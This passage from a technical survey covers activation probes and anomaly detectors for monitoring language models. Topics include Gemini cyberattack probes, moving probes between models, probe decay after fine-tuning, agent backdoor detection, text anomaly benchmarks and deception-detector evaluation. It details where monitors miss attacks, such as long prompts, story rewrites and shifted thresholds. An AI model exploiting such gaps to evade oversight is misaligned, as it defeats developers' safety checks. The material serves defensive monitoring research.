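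Developers sometimes know which kind of input their training data lacks but leave it out because of the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Google DeepMind, where researchers built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but users can also submit prompts of up to about a million tokens. To imitate these long prompts, the researchers placed short requests before, after or among large amounts of computer code.

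The table shows how often several detectors missed attacks or raised false alarms. The last column covers attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

| Detector | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long | Missed, several turns | Missed, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
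| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 44.78% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose an attack contains 20 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.2, which is above a threshold of 0. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same attack, the average is almost exactly −1. An attention probe can give the suspicious tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can still outweigh them.

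Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless 100-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will almost certainly cause one. The MultiMax probe in the table flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and a version with twice as many components flagged 82.14%.

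Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This limits the influence of a single odd token without letting the rest of the prompt dilute a short attack. Trained without any long prompts, the probe performed nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them. Including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

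The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and improves a program, to search about 2,500 probe designs. One of the resulting probes missed 4.76% of long attacks. Training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the version with the best validation score helped much less than changing the design.

None of these remedies solved the problems caused by the other shifts. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories and about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such multi-turn conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both when prompted to classify the requests directly, but it cost much more. The researchers therefore let the probe decide clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a slightly lower estimated error than Gemini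 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

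## Moving a fitted detector from one language model to another

Developers regularly replace their models, and each time they may have to collect new labelled examples and train new probes. Reusing the old probes would avoid this work, but a probe's weights, like an anomaly detector's mean and covariance, are defined in one model's coordinates. Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 coordinates per layer and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a probe for one doesn't fit the other. Models can also differ in their number of layers, so it is unclear which layer of the new model to use.

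Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates, so a probe from one will run on the other. Johnston and colleagues refitted their detectors for each model, but Bakker and Louizos moved supervised probes between them unchanged in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). On multiple-choice trivia, the moved probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes used on their original model. On a test of unsafe replies, the moved probes averaged 0.497.

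The two models' coordinates do not correspond, so a moved probe measures an essentially arbitrary direction, which can align by chance with the right direction or its opposite. Individual trivia results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. On another safety task, in which each model judged its own replies, the average was 0.639, but a developer without labels could not tell which probes had aligned with the right direction.

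### Angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos solve the coordinate problem by describing each input through its relation to other inputs. They choose a set of k anchor examples and run the same anchors through every model. For each input x, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x) and measure its angle to the vector for each anchor aᵢ:

s(x, aᵢ) = arccos[g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖)]

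The input's new description is the list of its k angles:

R(x) = [s(x, a₁), s(x, a₂), …, s(x, aₖ)]

This list is the same length for every model, and its first entry always refers to the same anchor. The researchers used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety. They trained a supervised probe on the angles from one model, then applied it unchanged to the angles from another. The new model must process the anchors once, but the method needs no labels from it.

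For example, suppose model A has two coordinates, with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A safe reply is at (4, 3) and an unsafe one at (3, 4). The safe reply is 37° from the first anchor and 53° from the second, and these angles are reversed for the unsafe reply. Model B stores the same information with the coordinates swapped, so the anchors are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the safe reply is at (3, 4) and the unsafe one is at (4, 3).

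A standard probe that subtracts the first coordinate from the second scores the safe reply −1 and the unsafe reply 1 in model A, but 1 and −1 in model B. A probe that subtracts the angle to the second anchor from the angle to the first scores the safe reply −16° and the unsafe reply 16° in both models.

Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling preserve angles, but real models also differ in other ways. If model B tripled its first coordinate, the safe reply would be at (9, 4) with a score of 42°, and the unsafe one would be at (12, 3) with a score of 62°. The ranking would still be correct, but a threshold of 0 would now flag both replies.

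These distortions can lower a detector's performance. When Bakker and Louizos replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, its AUROC after transfer to a new model averaged only 0.577 and 0.629 on the two safety datasets. Rescaling the angles with the mean and spread of the new model's anchors raised these scores to 0.765 and 0.780. Linear probes gained little or nothing from rescaling.

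Moschella and colleagues introduced the idea of using anchors in 2023 as a way to reuse parts of separately trained networks. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) used words and word fragments shared by two language models as anchors to transfer a learned prompt from one model to the other.

### How much of the score survived

The trivia and safety tests used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems to be useful, so the mathematics test used a different group of four: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

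In the main trivia test, the probe used the activations just before the model answered to predict which option was correct. The safety probe predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label the model's reply unsafe. The mathematics probe used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right.

For each target model, the researchers had one candidate probe from each of the other models. They chose the probe that worked best on the remaining source models, without using any labels from the target. The table gives average AUROCs, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

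| Task | Standard probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe, moved | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.769 | 79% |
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| MMLU, four options | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.943 | 99% |
| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| SciQ, four options | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.980 | 99% |
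| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Safety, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The share kept is the ratio of the two anchor probes' scores above chance. For mathematics, it is (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5) = 0.280/0.318, or 88%. The moved probe did as well on mathematics as a standard probe trained on the target model.

Bakker and Louizos report an average share of 91% for trivia, which includes a much lower 59% on two-option TruthfulQA. Choosing the source probe carefully helped. Without that step, the average AUROC was 0.811 on BeaverTails and 0.752 on mathematics.

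The probes may have scored almost perfectly on SciQ and MMLU because they detected which answer the model was about to give, not which answer was true. The six models answered 95.8% of the two-option SciQ questions correctly, so a probe that detected only the model's answer would look like a good detector of the truth. Probes trained to predict the model's own answer transferred almost perfectly between models, with AUROCs of at least 0.983. This is evidence that models represent their choices in compatible ways, but it doesn't show that a transferred probe can detect the truth when the model's answer is wrong, which is when a monitor is most valuable.

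Probes also still worked to some extent when both the model and the data changed. Probes trained on competition mathematics problems and moved to another model scored 0.705 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 0.630 for a standard probe used on the model it was trained on. Safety probes were less consistent, scoring 0.796 when moved from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails and to a new model, and 0.651 in the opposite direction.

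### Failures of moved probes

On two-option TruthfulQA, every probe from another model scored near or below chance on Llama 3.2 3B, with an average AUROC of 0.464. A probe trained on Llama's own anchor angles worked well, so the activations did contain the information.

Llama 3.2 3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions, with 55.8% correct. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between the target model's accuracy and the AUROC of moved probes was 0.976. Part of that correlation comes from differences between datasets, since SciQ was easy for every model and TruthfulQA was hard. But on two-option TruthfulQA alone, the six models also ranked in the same order by accuracy and by AUROC. This would be expected if moved probes mainly detect the model's choice, because a choice that is right 55.8% of the time is weak evidence of the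 truth.

Transfer failed most clearly in mathematics. On GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model outside the original group, moved probes scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. With half as many training examples, the scores were almost the same, at 0.531 and 0.785. Trivia probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.944, so the anchors were useful on this model for at least one task.

GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the mathematics test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos say that this design may have contributed but that they cannot separate its effect from those of other differences in design and training. Another possible cause is that GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before answering, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the opening of an ordinary solution.

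Safety probes had mixed results on three newer models. The figures after ± are standard errors over three runs.

| Model | Dataset | Unsafe replies | Probe trained on that model | Moved probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | BeaverTails | 1.0% | 0.951 | 0.792 ± 0.030 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Toxic-chat | 9.0% | 0.896 | 0.876 ± 0.014 |
| Gemma 3 12B | BeaverTails | 4.8% | 0.856 | 0.630 ± 0.075 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Toxic-chat | 11.8% | 0.869 | 0.726 ± 0.114 |
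| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 1.5% | 0.852 | 0.575 ± 0.126 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 10.3% | 0.731 | 0.669 ± 0.038 |

The BeaverTails scores are very uncertain because these models rarely gave unsafe replies. Each test set had 200 prompts, so an unsafe rate of 1.5% is only three replies, and one of the OLMo test sets had none. A shortage of unsafe replies does not explain the weak result for Gemma on Toxic-chat, where nearly 12% of replies were unsafe.

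Moving a probe also reduced performance more at a strict threshold than the AUROC indicates. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the share of unsafe BeaverTails replies that the probe caught fell from 82.0% on its own model to 63.5% on a new one. On Toxic-chat it fell from 65.9% to 53.0%. In mathematics, the share of correct solutions that the probe recognised fell from 49.1% to 38.7%. On two-option TruthfulQA, moved probes identified only 34.0% of positive cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

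Even these figures are for a threshold that gives exactly 10% false alarms on the new model. A developer who kept the old threshold could do worse, as in the example with the tripled coordinate.

Model family helps little in predicting failure. Safety probes averaged 0.849 between models of the same family and 0.808 between other pairs, and similarity in size made no difference. The source model mattered more. Probes from Mistral 7B averaged 0.664 on other models, while those from the other five averaged between 0.821 and 0.876. As a target, however, Mistral 7B was among the easiest models to monitor. The BeaverTails probe from Mistral 7B scored 0.429 on Llama 3.1 8B, so anchors did not always fix the original problem even for this pair.

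Bakker and Louizos also checked whether detectors transfer better between models that arrange the anchors similarly. The correlation between this similarity and AUROC was only 0.146, with an uncertainty range that included zero. They found no reliable way to predict an individual failure without labels.

Models do share some structure, though. In another experiment, the researchers hid which anchor was which and tried to match the 600 anchors across two models using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. For pairs of models from different families, the figure was 10.3% on BeaverTails and 5.3% on Toxic-chat.

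### From a small Llama to a large one

Training a probe on a small model takes less compute, so Bakker and Louizos tested whether that probe would work on a much larger model. They used three Llama models and a broad selection of two-option MMLU questions. Rows show the model each probe was trained on, and columns show the model it was tested on.

| Source | 1B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
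| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model worked almost as well on the 70-billion-parameter model as a probe trained on that larger model. The probe trained on the 70-billion-parameter model was no better than guessing when applied to the 1-billion-parameter model.

The small model's probe also did much better on the large model than on the small one. This may be because the probe detects which option a model favours, and the 70-billion-parameter model favours the right one more often. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the small model's probe uses features that persist in larger models, while the large model's probe uses finer distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently. Both explanations are tentative. The experiment covers only one model family and one task, and a probe for deception might not transfer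 in the same way.

### Learned maps between models

Researchers can also learn a translation between two models. They run the same texts through both and fit a matrix W and a vector b so that

h_A ≈ W h_B + b

where h_A and h_B are the activations of models A and B on the same text. To use model A's probe on model B, they translate B's activations into A's coordinates and score the result. A learned map can undo distortions that anchors cannot, including the tripled coordinate in the earlier example. But a full map between two layers of 4,096 coordinates has nearly 17 million weights to fit, and each new pair of models needs its own map.

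In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervised probes transfer between two small Pythia models. On average over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter model was about as accurate on translated activations from the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. The two models come from the same family and learned from the same data, which probably makes translation easier.

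The translation still loses information. When Chen and colleagues fed translated activations from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model into the later layers of the 9-billion-parameter version, the combined model had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the small model alone and 2.36 for the large one.

Most other work on learned maps transfers steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) translated such vectors between Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. Harmfulness vectors translated from another model made 88% to 98% of replies harmful, about the same as each model's own vector. Without steering, at most 4% of replies were harmful.

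*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) also found that steering vectors from small models could work in large ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) obtained its map between models without running any text, by aligning the vectors that each model uses to choose its next token. Steering vectors mapped this way from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects on the 8-billion-parameter model.

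Steering is an easier test than detection because the researcher can adjust the vector's strength until it works. The vector also only has to push activations in roughly the right direction, while a detector has to rank individual inputs correctly. Success can vary even within one kind of steering. When Chen and colleagues used translated vectors to change the language of a model's replies, the vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

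Small-scale tests also suggest that probes may transfer less reliably between model families than within one. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, a linear map fitted on general text worked well between two Llama models but gave weak and inconsistent results from Gemma to Qwen.

Bakker and Louizos contrast their method with two that require new training for each model or pair of models. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) fitted a map for each pair of models to transfer interventions such as steering. Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) trained a shared hallucination detector with a separate adapter for each model. No head-to-head comparison on the same monitoring tasks shows whether the simpler anchor method is less accurate, or by how much.

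### When the monitored model is updated

A developer may keep the same model but change its weights. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained supervised linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested the frozen probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. Some updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small additional matrices, or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

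Quantisation did little damage to the detectors' AUROC, which fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 tests and never dropped below 0.70. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests after LoRA and in 54% after QLoRA. With either method, about one test in seven ended below 0.70. These percentages are less precise than the number of tests implies, because many tests used the same updated model with a slightly different probe.

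The damage also depended on what the probe was for. The table combines all the updates.

| Probe detects | AUROC before update | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at 1% false alarms | Tests with AUROC loss of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
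| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

A small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger drop in detection at a low false-alarm rate. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points.

Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had usually survived the update. The old probes failed because fine-tuning had moved the relevant direction, though less than switching models does.

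That suggests probes can be repaired without new labels. Duan ran a set of unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions, learned a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes had degraded enough to need repair. The map repaired all of them by a lenient criterion, which required a probe to regain half the score it had lost or score above 0.70. Typical recovery was much better. Personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

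Bakker and Louizos tested anchor probes in a similar setting, using the same unsafe and safe-looking requests but different fine-tuning data. On Qwen2.5 7B, standard probes lost 0.048 to 0.081, while anchor probes lost at most 0.012. On Qwen2.5 3B, standard probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 and anchor probes lost 0.033 to 0.042. Standard probes are therefore not always as stable as Duan's results suggest.

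Some of the anchor probe's stability may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors. The anchor probe combined six layers, while the standard figure is an average over probes that each used one layer. Anchor probes that used a single layer lost between 0.065 and 0.130 on Qwen2.5 7B, more than the standard probes lost. Testing a standard probe trained on all six layers together would show how much combining layers contributes.

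### Detectors that use outputs

A detector based on a model's outputs avoids the problem of incompatible coordinates, but it can still fail on a new model. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) trained supervised detectors on records of AI agents' actions, using 51 measurements such as the time between steps, the number of files read and the order of tool calls. The records came from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and half of them involved a simulated backdoor. Detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on and 49.2% on the others, where guessing would give 50%.

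Sanna attributes the gap mainly to timing, which varied greatly between models, while the order and structure of the actions were more stable. If one model is slower than another, a detector fitted to one might flag nearly all of the other's records or none of them. Accuracy at a fixed threshold would then be close to 50% even if the detector ranked the records well. Training on all six models, with the model's name as an extra input, raised accuracy to 90.6%, but this requires labelled examples from every model.

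Detectors fitted to a model's outputs can also transfer well. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) trained a detector on one model's responses and used it unchanged on another's, with models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. The detector beat the target model's own confidence as a signal of hallucination in 17 of 18 transfers. On average, this advantage disappeared when the dataset changed as well as the model.

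### Anomaly detectors fitted only to trusted data

No published experiment seems to have fitted an anomaly detector to trusted data on one language model and applied it unchanged to another. Anomaly detectors need this kind of transfer less than supervised probes do, because a developer who has trusted prompts can run them through the new model and refit the detector without labels. The anchor method requires a similar run anyway.

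Refitting assumes that the new model behaves normally on those prompts. If a developer suspects that fine-tuning has changed how the model handles even routine requests, a description of the old model's normal activity could be more trustworthy, because a refitted detector would treat the changed behaviour as normal.

Methods that transfer probes well may work poorly for a fitted anomaly detector. *PRISM* (2026), which transfers interventions between models that use software tools, fits its linear map on harmless inputs only, so it needs no examples of misbehaviour. But it discards the directions in which those inputs vary least, which the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily.

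The angles between inputs and anchors can also shift from one model to another. Suppose normal inputs to the old model have an average angle of 60° to some anchor, with a standard deviation of 2°, and the average in the new model is 66°. If the angles were uncorrelated, that anchor alone would add about (6/2)² = 9 to the squared distance of a typical normal input. With 300 anchors, small shifts like this could make every input look anomalous. Rescaling the angles with the new model's anchors would reduce the problem, but it would partly refit the detector.

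Researchers could test transfer between models directly with the quirky models. On addition, Mahalanobis detectors refitted to each model ranked the prompts perfectly on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could fit a detector to anchor angles from the quirky Mistral model, check that it still works there, and then use it to score the Llama model's prompts. If it failed on Llama but a detector refitted to Llama's own angles succeeded, the move between models would be the cause of the failure.

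## What a score on one benchmark can and cannot show

Some benchmarks compare many anomaly detectors on many text datasets. A language model turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and a detector looks for unusual vectors. This task is simpler than mechanistic anomaly detection because the anomaly is a text with unusual content, not a model that behaves unusually. Even so, the best method varies from dataset to dataset.

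### Nineteen methods on eight datasets

In *NLP-ADBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) converted eight classification datasets into anomaly-detection tests by making one class in each the anomaly and discarding most of its examples. In AG News, for instance, world news is the anomaly, and the normal stories are about sport, business and technology. The researchers fitted each method to 70% of the normal texts and tested it on the remaining normal texts and the anomalies.

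The table gives AUROCs for four of the 19 methods. DATE trains a network on normal text to detect replaced words. ECOD measures how extreme each coordinate of an embedding is, and LUNAR uses a neural network to compare an embedding with its nearest neighbours. The embeddings come from BERT, an older Google model, or from a newer OpenAI model.

| Dataset | DATE | ECOD, OpenAI | LUNAR, BERT | LUNAR, OpenAI |
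|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.812 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.923 |
| BBC News | 0.903 | 0.722 | 0.926 | 0.973 |
| N24News | 0.749 | 0.734 | 0.628 | 0.832 |
| Emotion | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.519 | 0.933 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.609 | 0.598 | 0.652 | 0.945 |
| Movie reviews | 0.519 | 0.737 | 0.469 | 0.647 |
| Email spam | 0.970 | 0.926 | 0.842 | 0.934 |
| SMS spam | 0.940 | 0.432 | 0.695 | 0.719 |

LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings had the highest score of all 19 methods on five datasets. DATE scored highest on the two spam sets, and ECOD scored highest on movie reviews. Someone who tested only on SMS spam would prefer DATE, which scored 0.22 higher than LUNAR there, but LUNAR scored 0.34 higher than DATE on Yelp reviews.

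Li and colleagues suggest that DATE suits short texts with telltale words, such as spam messages full of phone numbers and urgent phrases. But DATE scored only 0.629 on Emotion, which has the shortest texts and ranks highest on their own measure of telltale words, so their explanation does not reliably predict where DATE will do well.

The embedding can matter more than the detector. Changing from BERT to OpenAI embeddings raised LUNAR's score on Emotion from 0.519 to 0.933. The same change lowered the score of DeepSVDD, which learns a sphere around the normal texts, from 0.694 to 0.442 on email spam.

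### The same emails with a different trusted set

In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors with eight embeddings on six datasets. They fitted each detector to all the data, about 3% to 5% of which were anomalies, without setting aside clean examples.

TAD-Bench and NLP-ADBench appear to use the same 3,432 normal emails and 146 spam emails, since the counts match and the source is the same. With the same OpenAI embedding model, the local outlier factor scored 0.926 on these emails in NLP-ADBench and 0.405 in TAD-Bench. On SMS spam, it scored 0.786 in NLP-ADBench and 0.472 in TAD-Bench.

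Contamination of the fitting data probably explains much of this difference. Cao and colleagues found that spam messages form compact clusters. If the fitting data include spam, each spam message has close neighbours and no longer looks unusual. With the same embeddings, a simple nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.954 on fake news about COVID but 0.170 on SMS spam, probably for the same reason. Text preparation also differed between the two benchmarks, so contamination may not be the only cause.

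Nearly every combination scored poorly on hate speech and offensive language, rarely above 0.6. These anomalies were scattered among normal texts, and their meaning often depended on context that the text lacked. The offensive-language set also contained only 21 anomalies. One nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.559 on it, with an estimated standard error of about 0.07, so its score is indistinguishable from guessing.

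### Embeddings from Llama and Mistral

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) combines 33 embeddings with ten detectors on 12 test sets. Some embeddings average the vectors for all the tokens in a text, and others use only the last token's vector. The benchmark includes embeddings from versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce embeddings. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten detectors, for one kind of fine-tuning.

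| Dataset | Llama 3, all tokens | Mistral, all tokens | Llama 3, last token | Mistral, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 0.866 | 0.654 | 0.907 | 0.837 |
| Enron emails | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.800 | 0.813 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 0.696 | 0.720 | 0.672 | 0.711 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.636 | 0.529 | 0.562 | 0.603 |

Llama did better on SMS spam, and Mistral did better on Enron emails, where the anomalies are messages from accounts that sent only one. On scientific abstracts, the better model depended on which tokens the embedding used.

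With all tokens averaged, Llama scored higher than Mistral on nine of the 12 sets and had a higher overall average, 0.81 to 0.76. On the quirky models, its average was lower than Mistral's. The two comparisons use different versions of the models and different kinds of anomaly, so they don't conflict, but neither supports a general claim that one model is easier to monitor.

Scores within a single dataset are more predictable. Xiao and Fan hid half of the scores for each dataset and estimated them from the other half, treating each score as the product of one number for the embedding and one for the detector. The average error was between 2.5% and 7%, depending on the dataset. The estimates were this accurate partly because many of the scores are similar. The method could save a developer from testing every combination of embedding and detector, but they would still need labelled anomalies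 from the new dataset to get the first scores.

### Why no detector can be best everywhere

Better engineering cannot remove all of this variation, because trusted examples do not determine what the anomalies look like. Suppose every normal input is either A or B, with equal probability. The anomalies could all be A or all be B, and the trusted data would be the same in either case.

A detector that gives A the higher score has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first world, because an anomaly outscores half of the normal inputs and ties with the other half. In the second world its AUROC is 0.25. Giving B the higher score reverses these results, and giving both the same score yields 0.5 in both worlds. Every rule therefore averages 0.5 across the two worlds, and more trusted data would not help. An offline detector could do better by checking whether the test batch contained too many As or too many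 Bs.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove more general results of this kind, extending a paper they published in 2022. They call detection learnable if some algorithm A, fitted to n normal examples S, satisfies

E[sup_r AUROC(r; D) − AUROC(A(S); D)] ≤ ε(n)

for every situation D that it might face. The first term inside the brackets is the best AUROC that any available scoring rule r could reach in that situation. The bound ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. The definition thus requires one algorithm to approach the best possible result whatever the anomalies are.

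No algorithm can do this if the anomalies can have any distribution, except in the trivial case where the available scoring rules never rank two inputs in opposite orders. If anomalies never coincide with normal inputs, a perfect detector exists in principle, since it could flag everything outside the normal region. But Fang and colleagues show that detectors of limited complexity still cannot learn to do this in general if there are enough possible inputs.

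Their positive results hold only in restricted situations. For example, detection is learnable for images when the anomalies clearly differ from the normal images in both subject and style. They conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations and not expect a universal one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results are too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a single guarantee covers every situation, from non-uniform learnability, where the number of examples needed can vary. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. This helps when more data would eventually be enough, but not with A and B, where even unlimited trusted data could not distinguish the two worlds.

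### From AUROC to alarms

A high AUROC can also give the wrong impression of how a detector would work in use. As an illustration, assume that the scores of normal and anomalous inputs both have normal distributions with the same spread. If the two averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

An AUROC of 0.95 means that the average anomaly scores about 2.33 standard deviations above the average normal input (d ≈ 2.33). A threshold that only 1% of normal inputs exceed falls at about the same point, so the detector catches about 50% of anomalies. With an AUROC of 0.80, d is 1.19, and the same threshold catches only about 13%.

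Most alarms will still be false if anomalies are rare. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, a million inputs include 1,000 anomalies and 999,000 normal inputs, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces 9,990 false alarms. The detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 500 of the anomalies, so about 5% of its alarms are real, compared with about 1% for the detector with an AUROC of 0.80.

| AUROC | Anomalies caught, 1% false alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Anomalies caught, 0.1% false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
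|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 1.3% | 3% | 2.8% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 4.8% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 7.7% | 58% | 37% |

If about one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches every anomaly with a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 9% of its alarms will be real. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged inputs. Sending about 1% of inputs to a second check that uses more resources may be reasonable, but blocking them may not be.

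Real scores need not follow these distributions, and a developer cannot tell from AUROC alone whether they do. Suppose a detector ranks 90% of anomalies above every normal input but cannot distinguish the other 10%, all of one kind, from normal inputs. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, the same as that of the detector that catches 50%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, it catches about 90% of anomalies and misses almost all of that one kind.

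Some benchmarks also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how rare anomalies are, but in the test set rather than in use. In Text-ADBench, one OpenAI embedding averaged an AUPRC of 0.670 on IMDB film reviews and 0.176 on 20 Newsgroups discussion posts. Its AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.548 and 0.518. The main difference was that anomalies made up 62.5% of the IMDB test set and 12% of the 20 Newsgroups test set.

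### What an average hides

In Johnston and colleagues' tests on Llama, the Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.96 on the five arithmetic sets and below 0.55 on the other five. Its average of 0.741 alone would suggest a mediocre detector. A researcher who tested only one of the ten sets, chosen at random, would have been equally likely to find the method nearly perfect or nearly useless.

The average also depends on how many similar datasets the benchmark contains. Counting the five arithmetic sets as a single task would lower the average from 0.741 to 0.57. Text-ADBench has a similar imbalance, because five of its 12 test sets come from the same collection of encyclopedia entries.

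### The case for and against artificial tests

A major advantage of quirky models and planted backdoors over natural failures is that researchers know which inputs should trigger the unusual behaviour. They can also change one feature, as EleutherAI did with the characters' names, and repeat the whole test with modest effort. They could not do this with a collection of real incidents.

The disadvantage is that these anomalies are unusually simple. Each is a behaviour added by fine-tuning that follows one fixed rule and is triggered by a name or phrase. Johnston and colleagues call their manipulations "quite artificial". They expect real tasks to differ systematically, and detection performance to change systematically as a result, possibly falling to chance. They recommend using benchmarks closer to the intended task.

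Image research offers a precedent for this concern. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) reports that the detectors of the time quickly became little better than guessing when tested on realistic, high-dimensional images.

An artificial test is still useful for ruling methods out. If a detector misses a strong, repeated quirk that the model has clearly learned, there is little reason to trust it with subtler behaviour. Success is weaker evidence, because the detector may have relied on the features that made the test easy.

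### The shortage of labelled real cases

Following that advice is difficult because calculating an anomaly detector's AUROC requires labelled anomalies, even though fitting the detector does not. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of deception they can confidently label. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

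Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without reasoning about their beliefs. Smith and colleagues put a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice in the same category, since it probably just carries out a trained response. EleutherAI's quirky models closely resemble this example. A detector could recognise such reflexes but miss deliberate deception, or the reverse, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

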